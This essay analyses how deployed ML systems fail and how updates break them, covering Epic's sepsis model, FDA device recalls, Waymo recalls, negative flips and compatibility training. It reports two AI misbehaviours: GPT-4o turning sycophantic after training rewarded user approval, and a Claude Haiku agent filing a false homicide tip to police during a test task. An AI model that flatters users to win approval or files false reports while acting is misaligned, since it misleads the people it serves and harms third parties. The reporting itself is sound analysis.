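Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases among Michigan Medicine patients, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalizations. Only 12 percent of those alerts were correct. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. The study that reported these results appeared in June 2021, about three years after the model's release, and its authors called it the first independent validation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

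Singh traced the gap to the labels. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognized, at the time they recognized it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that data leakage from using antibiotics as predictors may also have contributed.

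A later Michigan study, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), measured how much the timing matters. The researchers calculated the AUROC three times, using the scores that the model had given 77,000 adult patients in routine care. With scores from the whole hospital stay, it was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62. With only the scores from before the first order for a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood, it was 0.53, little better than guessing. A hospital that used the whole stay would have concluded that it had an excellent model, even though the model did worst in the hours when a warning could have told doctors something new.

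### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had left out the tuning that hospitals must do before they use the model. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. The company argued that even in the study's set-up, the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Jercich gives the statement at length in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

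The point about thresholds is weak because Michigan's hospitals used a threshold of 6 on their wards, and many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67 percent of cases. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they amount to one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert.

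Epic had better evidence that alerts can help. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic cited a sample of 11,500 patients in which sepsis mortality was 4 percent lower with its system. Physicians at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. These results are compatible with the Michigan figures, because a model can speed up treatment for the patients it flags and still miss most patients with sepsis. The two sides had used different definitions of sepsis and of when it starts, and Singh did not think that Epic had miscalculated.

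### Secrecy without complexity

Version 1 was a penalized logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model in use. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of sepsis, the x's are the patient's features and the b's are the weights. "Penalized" means that training favored small weights, to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Anyone with the formula could have looked up whether an order for antibiotics raised the score. Version 1 was therefore opaque because of secrecy, Burrell's first kind of opacity, and not because of the depth of a neural network.

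Epic disputes that its model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs, as well as accuracy figures on a customer website. If so, the model was hidden mainly from outside researchers and the public, while hundreds of hospitals had access and published no independent check for about three years. Access helps little unless someone is assigned to use it, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them on their own patients. The scores and the patients' outcomes were enough to discover the problem, and the formula would mainly have helped to explain it.

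### The replacement

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in August 2022. It also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company says this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. However, the definition came out in 2016, two years before that model's release.

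Users may keep running the old version after a correction is released. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1, seven years after its release and four years after the Michigan study.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own past patients. They set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, to make the sites comparable.

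| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients (shadow running). Its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84 and its positive predictive value between 7 and 14 percent, so version 2 was clearly better. Version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

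The thresholds are more worrying, because if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer, while the software ran normally. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour without a blood count, and the study had to exclude them.

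The labels could also hide errors, as with rejected loan applicants. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors and the model both missed a case and nobody treated it, the researchers' data listed the patient as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to raise an alert counted as correct.

The method of counting can hide a weakness even when the patients and labels are the same. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied version 2 in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals. They first used the usual method of taking one score per hospitalization. For a patient with sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest score of the stay. This method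 gave an AUROC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one.

This method doesn't count false alarms from earlier in a septic patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also usually went home within hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The researchers then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest recent score and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting them for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could block a later correct one.

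The Massachusetts hospitals used the general version of the model, without local tuning. Wong and colleagues, who studied tuned versions, also scored individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The difference is probably due partly to tuning and partly to the two teams' methods. A nurse who has to respond to each alert would find the hourly figures more informative than the higher ones.

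### What recalls reveal

The record is more systematic for medical devices, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes recalls. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to test it prospectively on people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether devices without reported clinical validation were recalled more often.

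By November 2024, 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, in 182 recall events. Lee and colleagues found that 43 percent of these events came within a year of authorization, about twice the share reported for all 510(k) devices. The largest group, 109 events, involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Correction was often slow, with 108 recalls still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. Devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, specialty and clearance period.

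Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that their products have more users who could notice a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The median time from authorization to recall was 458 days. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one, but the evidence linking clinical studies to fewer recalls was much less certain once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Among the reported problems, the clearest warning sign was a problem with use, such as people not using the software as its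 maker expected. Devices with such reports were recalled at about three times the rate of those without them, though the plausible range ran from no difference to more than ten times.

The median of 458 days does not measure how long an error typically stays hidden. It is counted from authorization, but a later update may have introduced the fault. More importantly, it covers only faults found before the study ended. Suppose half of all faults take one year to surface and half take ten, and every device has been on the market for three years. The recall database would contain only the one-year faults, and the median delay would be one year.

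Recall data also omit repairs that a company ships as ordinary updates, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1 percent of those that are purely software. Pure software may be safer, or users may notice a broken machine more easily than a wrong number on a screen. Recall data cannot settle which, because a device with no recall may never have been properly checked. Such checks are rare, as the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) indicates.

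### One fault in thousands of cars

In 2026, by contrast, Waymo detected a problem on freeways quickly but corrected it slowly. On April 19, five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, as another had done on April 11. The company's safety committee began its review on April 20, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. The recall of 3,871 vehicles, in practice a software update, began on June 16, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

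Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred the cars from its freeways starting November 11. The state's motor-vehicle department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it still had no final fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

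All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, so a fault in one is probably present in thousands, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure sign is only one driver. The company can find such a fault more easily by pooling events from the whole fleet, and it can switch off freeway driving everywhere at once, but every car may remain exposed until the repair works. Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which Rivers also cites, is an average over all driving, so it does not rule out such a fault.

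It is unclear whether the June update failed or the autumn incidents had a different cause. It is also unclear whether Waymo's 2025 school bus update worked. NHTSA began investigating this in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after the company had said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

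### A false tip to the police

An error's trace may also reach people who have no reason to suspect that a model left it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one of these, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

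The police had evidence of the error, but the tip was marked as spam, so they took it for ordinary junk. Anthropic knew which model it had sent to which pages, but it did not notify the police until October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

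## Why can an improved model make its users' decisions worse?

An update can raise a model's accuracy and still make it wrong on cases it used to get right. Suppose an insurer tests the old and new versions of a fraud model on the same 10,000 labelled claims. The old version gets 90 percent right and the new one 92 percent.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
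| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new version fixes 500 errors and introduces 300. Each of those 300 is a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate (NFR) as the share of such cases among all N test cases:

NFR = (number of cases with old output = y and new output ≠ y) / N

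Here y is the correct label, and the rate is 300/10,000, or 3 percent. Some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give 300/9,000, or 3.3 percent. Sheng and Lu (2026) do this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*.

The gain in accuracy equals the fixes minus the negative flips. A gain of two points could therefore also come from 200 fixes and no new errors, or from 900 fixes and 700 new errors. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) makes the same point about language models. These updates look the same if you compare only the two accuracy figures, but the updates would feel very different to a claims handler who has spent a year learning when to trust the old version.

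### Why retraining breaks cases that worked

The usual training objective compares a model's outputs only with the labels. It gives no extra weight to cases that the previous version got right, so an underspecified training procedure can produce a new version with the same error rate but different errors.

Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Each classified 78.3 percent of the test images correctly, but they gave different answers on 10.4 percent of them. If half of those differences were negative flips, as the researchers assume, replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on about 5 percent of the images without improving accuracy. In another experiment, both versions started from the same pre-trained network, and the negative flip rate was still 7.8 percent.

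Reordering the training examples or adding new ones can also change which cases the model gets wrong, and Hatherley cites evidence that added data sometimes lowers accuracy for the subgroup the model serves worst. For example, an insurer that adds thousands of claims from young drivers may get a model that handles those claims better but handles farm machinery claims worse.

### An experiment with a fallible assistant

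In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how such changes affect a model's users. They hired online workers to play a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept the recommendation, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

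Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first, so a worker who accepted every recommendation would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed. Its errors followed a simple rule, such as failing on blue squares, and workers saw the result after every decision.

Each game had 150 objects. After the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 percent of the time. For one group, the rule for Marvin's errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares). A third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

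Compatible updates improved the teams' results. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because workers had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again. Their results eventually stabilized.

The damage can be so large because of the payoffs. A worker who knows the original rule perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose that, after the update, all 15 errors per 100 fall on objects that the worker has learned to accept. The worker now accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, and earns 20 cents. Once the worker has learned the new rule, earnings rise to $3.40. Compared with earnings before the update, the worker loses an average of 3 cents on each object handled with the outdated rule and gains only 0.2 cents on each one handled with the new rule. Handling just five objects with the outdated rule would therefore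 lose more than the worker gains on the other 70.

This is an extreme case, and the game is artificial. Bansal and colleagues made the correct answers random so that nobody could become an expert at the task, whereas a doctor can often recognize a bad recommendation without knowing anything about the model. But the workers got immediate feedback and had a simple rule to discover. A doctor may wait months for an outcome, and a neural network's errors rarely follow a rule about color and shape, so relearning could take much longer in a hospital.

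### Update opacity

Update opacity makes this relearning harder. Hatherley uses the term for cases where even experts who inspect the system cannot say why its answer to the same input has changed. Heat maps and other ordinary explanations do not solve the problem because they cover only the current version.

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's findings into a model in March and gets diagnosis x. The hospital updates the model in April, and in May a second patient with the same relevant findings gets diagnosis y. A doctor who works at two hospitals that retrain their copies of the model separately could get both diagnoses on the same day.

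The doctor then has to decide which output to believe. The newer one has only a modest advantage. In the insurance example, the two versions disagree on 800 claims, and the new version is right on 500 of them, or 62.5 percent. When the outputs come from two different hospitals, there may be no newer version to prefer. Hatherley worries that tired users will defer to the latest output.

One could object that this holds software to a higher standard than people, since senior doctors change their minds and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley agrees that unexplained changes cause trouble in these cases too, and mentions the confusion among health workers when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and one doctor affects far fewer decisions than a model used in hundreds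 of hospitals. The difference in scale is the stronger argument, since people often explain their own reasoning poorly.

### Explaining the change

A natural remedy is an explanation that compares the two versions. Hatherley calls this a bi-factual explanation because it compares two actual diagnoses, x from the old version for one patient and y from the new version for a similar patient. Most existing methods explain how the input would have to change for the current version to give a different answer. Like them, a bi-factual method would probably be only an approximation, and it could make a bad change look reasonable. It would also add to what a busy doctor has to read.

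Model versions are much easier to compare when the model is readable. If both versions are logistic regressions with the same features, an analyst can subtract the old weights from the new ones and see what changed. Hatherley therefore thinks that readable models may often be the best choice for high-stakes decisions until better remedies exist. Readable models make flips easier to explain but do not prevent them.

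Developers can also issue an "update card" with each release, listing changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. This takes less work than building a new explanation method, but a report about the model in general may not help a doctor with a particular patient. Developers often don't update their documentation, and if a model changes every other day, nobody can realistically write or read a card for each version.

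### Which updates should users hear about?

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, treat the problem as a failure of access to information. Nobody may have logged a change, the information may be in technical documents that users never see, or users may have it in a form they cannot absorb while working. Publishing more documents would address only the second failure and could make the third worse.

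They propose telling users only about changes that exceed a threshold. The developer first chooses a set of measurements that define what it means for the system to work properly, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. The values at time t form a list, m(t). If they fall so far that the system drops to a lower level of trustworthiness, the operator has to escalate, perhaps by restoring the old version. The disclosure rule covers the many updates that do not cause such a drop:

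If Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, disclose the update.

Here t₀ is the time of deployment, tᵢ is the time of the update, Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold. The simplest distance adds up the absolute differences. Suppose a model's AUROC rises from 0.90 to 0.91, while the share of older patients it recommends for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The distance is 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.09, which exceeds a threshold of 0.05 and would trigger disclosure to users. If the developer had measured only the AUROC, the distance would be 0.01, which would not trigger disclosure.

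Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an invented system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. New scanner software changes the images, so the developer retrains the model. Its overall performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors see a banner: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." They can tap once to open a summary of what changed, while auditors get the full technical record. Without the banner, a junior doctor might rely on habits formed with the old version. After a bad outcome, neither the developer nor the hospital could show that the doctor had known about the change.

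However, the rule compares summaries of each version, and these can stay the same while individual answers change. If an update causes 300 negative flips and 300 fixes, spread evenly across all patient groups, every accuracy figure may be unchanged and the distance will be zero. A developer could detect this by adding the negative flip rate, measured against the version at t₀, to the list.

The fixed baseline can also leave users uninformed when a change is reversed. Suppose the developer discloses a large change in June and reverses it in September. The September version is close to the original, so the rule requires no disclosure, even though users have adapted to the June version. Comparing each release with its predecessor as well would catch this. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds to each application, and have not tested whether such disclosures improve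 decisions.

### Training the new version to keep what worked

Developers can also try to prevent negative flips during training. Bansal and colleagues measure success with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the insurance example it is 8,700/9,000, or 96.7 percent. To raise it, they add a penalty to the training loss:

L_c = L + λD

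L is the ordinary loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ. With λ = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice as much as the same error on any other case.

Bansal and colleagues tried this on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. They trained a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. Without the penalty, the second model always had a higher AUROC but kept only 40 to 76 percent of the first model's correct answers. (Few real updates involve such a large jump in data, so the problem may usually be smaller.) With the penalty, they could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a large loss.

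The same idea worked less well on large image networks. Yan and colleagues trained one architecture twice on a standard set of photographs and compared several methods:

| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on cases the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

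On a second collection of photographs, of plants and animals, the extra weight backfired and raised the negative flip rate from 7.8 to 11.1 percent. Focal distillation was much more effective. It trains the new version to imitate the old version's raw outputs, with an additional loss for each example:

(α + β · c) × ½‖new outputs − old outputs‖²

Here c is 1 if the old version got the example right and 0 otherwise. With the researchers' settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the pull toward the old version is six times as strong on examples it got right as on those it got wrong. Per 10,000 images, this prevented about 409 negative flips but raised the total number of errors by 18. The ensembles, which average the outputs of 16 networks, did better on both measures but needed about 16 times as many parameters.

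Bansal and colleagues had found that imitation did worse than their simple penalty, probably because their old model was trained on only 200 examples and was a poor one to imitate, while Yan's two versions were about equally good. Compatibility training also requires reliable labels. Hatherley points out that there is no universally agreed test for sepsis, so a hospital could not be certain which of a sepsis model's old answers to keep.

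A developer could also protect the answers that matter most to each user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty this way and reports a better trade-off on average, but the benefit varied widely between users.

### Compatible updates of language models

Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted two generations of Meta's Llama model to a multiple-choice test of language understanding. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.74 to 72.91 percent, but 10.27 percent of the answers were negative flips.

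Their remedy is a compatibility adapter, a small set of additional parameters trained on top of the new model. For each word (strictly, each word fragment), the loss pulls the adapted model toward the new version if it predicts the right word and toward the old version if it predicts a wrong one. In the Llama update, the adapter reduced negative flips by about 40 percent and raised accuracy to 79.5 percent, perhaps because it combined knowledge from both versions.

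The method helped little when the old model was weak. In one update of Microsoft's Phi models, the old version solved only 3.4 percent of a set of school math problems. The adapter barely reduced negative flips and lowered the new version's accuracy from 30 to 27 percent. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that an adapter could pass on the old model's biases, which they did not investigate.

If developers cannot prevent flips, they could try to predict them and send risky questions back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested this on updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence in its answer predicted flips only weakly across all questions, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.63. The AUROCs rose to between 0.82 and 0.85 when the researchers considered only questions that the old version had got right, but nobody knows which questions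 those are when the model is in use. No other signal worked well across all tasks and updates.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 percent of questions to the old version. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain. It was 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems in the test. The operator would also have to keep both versions running.

Flips are harder to measure with a chatbot because its answers usually involve some randomness. If a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time both before and after an update, a test with one answer from each version will show a negative flip 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), even though the model's accuracy on that question hasn't changed. *Beyond the Mean* therefore recommends asking each question repeatedly and counting a change only if it is large compared with this noise. Sheng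 and Lu avoided the randomness by making the models always choose the most probable next word, which is not how most people use a chatbot.

Changes around the model can also cause flips. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts the queries that stop working when a developer replaces the search tool that supplies a language model with documents. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many correct answers a model loses as it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

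### Is it safer not to update?

A locked model gets worse as the world changes, which is why Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to updates, even though keeping the old version would avoid negative flips. If dataset shift has reduced the old fraud model's accuracy from 90 to 80 percent, a new version with 92 percent accuracy is an improvement of 12 points instead of two, which could justify a good deal of relearning by users.

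Users' knowledge of when a model is reliable can become outdated even if the model is locked. Suppose a doctor has found that a model is reliable for elderly patients, and a new treatment then changes how those patients fare. The model now makes more errors in the group where the doctor trusts it most, as it would after an incompatible update, although there is no release date to investigate and no developer who could send a notice.

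The case for updating is therefore strong when a model is deteriorating, and weaker when a new version offers a small average gain in a stable setting. Compatibility training can reduce the disruption, but it also ties the new version to the old one, and Hatherley notes that this may limit how well an update corrects for dataset shift. Compatibility training is especially risky under concept shift. In the example of the faked damage photographs, a new version might stop treating such photographs as a sign of honesty. That change will produce negative flips on claims from 2022, and a developer who penalizes those flips will train the new version to repeat an outdated judgment. The developer needs to count flips on recent claims, but the true labels for those claims may not be available yet.

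## How have updates to chatbots passed their tests and failed in use?

Developers can eventually check a fraud model's predictions against which claims turned out to be fraudulent, but no record will ever show the correct reply to many of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to quit a job. Developers therefore judge chatbot updates by substitutes, such as test questions, the impressions of their own staff and what users seem to like. In three well-documented cases, updates passed checks of this kind and then went wrong in use.

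### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

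OpenAI makes such updates in two steps. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI sets the weight of each.

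The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval carries 20 percent of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20 points of weight to approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

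Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that test skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

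Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", mostly because of its tone and style. The company weighed this against the good numbers and released the update. Willison (2025), in a commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers that decision the biggest mistake of the episode. The A/B test was a poor check because it counted some of the same clicks that the update had trained the model to attract. An evaluator who checks a cost-predicting health algorithm against costs has the same problem. Still, the testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight the warning deserved at the time.

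OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

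In the longer account, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try an update early. It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It would also announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

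### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

A chatbot relies on software to send each request to a suitable server and turn the model's calculations into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in this software that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first began on August 5, when 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set these up for an upcoming version that could take in up to a million tokens (words or word fragments). On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers raised the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to get it again for follow-up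 messages. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 percent, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent.

The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on August 25 on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The bug affected two Opus models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

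A repair exposed the third bug. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks one at random from the most likely. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation that ran at different numerical precision. In late August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. For some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

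Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try out the model, and releases changes to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A problem that affects few requests also barely changes the average score. If Sonnet 4 normally solved 80 percent of test tasks but only 60 percent on a wrong server, misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would lower the overall rate to 79.84 percent. An evaluator who knew the old rate would need about 490,000 tasks for an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level. At the peak of 16 percent, about 1,300 tasks would be enough, but only if they were routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

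Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers. The company planned better tools for investigating the cases that users report, but did not propose relaxing the rules.

The reports were confusing because some people had one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual, and the symptoms differed between models and platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but the change was so ordinary that nobody at Anthropic immediately connected the two. The company reversed the faulty TPU setting on September 2. It began to fix the routing on September 4 and finished on its own platforms and Google's by September 16. It undid the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, and for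 Opus 3 on September 12 after noticing that complaints about that model fitted the same bug.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

According to Anthropic, the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints lasted between 4 and 34 days, and each had gone through checks before release:

| Change | In effect | Days | Result of checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | Slightly worse answers, much less delay |
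| Deletion of earlier reasoning at every turn | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to 20 | 4 | No decline in several weeks of testing |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It told users about the new default and let them change it back, but most kept it, and many felt that the assistant had become less intelligent. The tests had correctly measured a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

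The deletion bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for an edit remain available. Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache to avoid processing it again with each message. After an hour without activity, the cached text is gone and Anthropic has to process the whole conversation again. Deleting old reasoning once at that point would have made it cheaper to resume work. Instead, the bug repeated the deletion with every later message, which made the cached text useless each time. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

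A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour cannot trigger this bug. Idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are routine for some heavy users. In a comment on Anthropic's report, Willison counted 11 of them on one computer and estimated that they took up more prompting time than new sessions. Anthropic's staff took over a week to find the cause. They had trouble reproducing the bug because of an unrelated internal experiment, and because a change in how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

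Under the length limit, the model was to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One of the added evaluations showed the 3 percent drop, so Anthropic could have detected it before the release with a suitable test.

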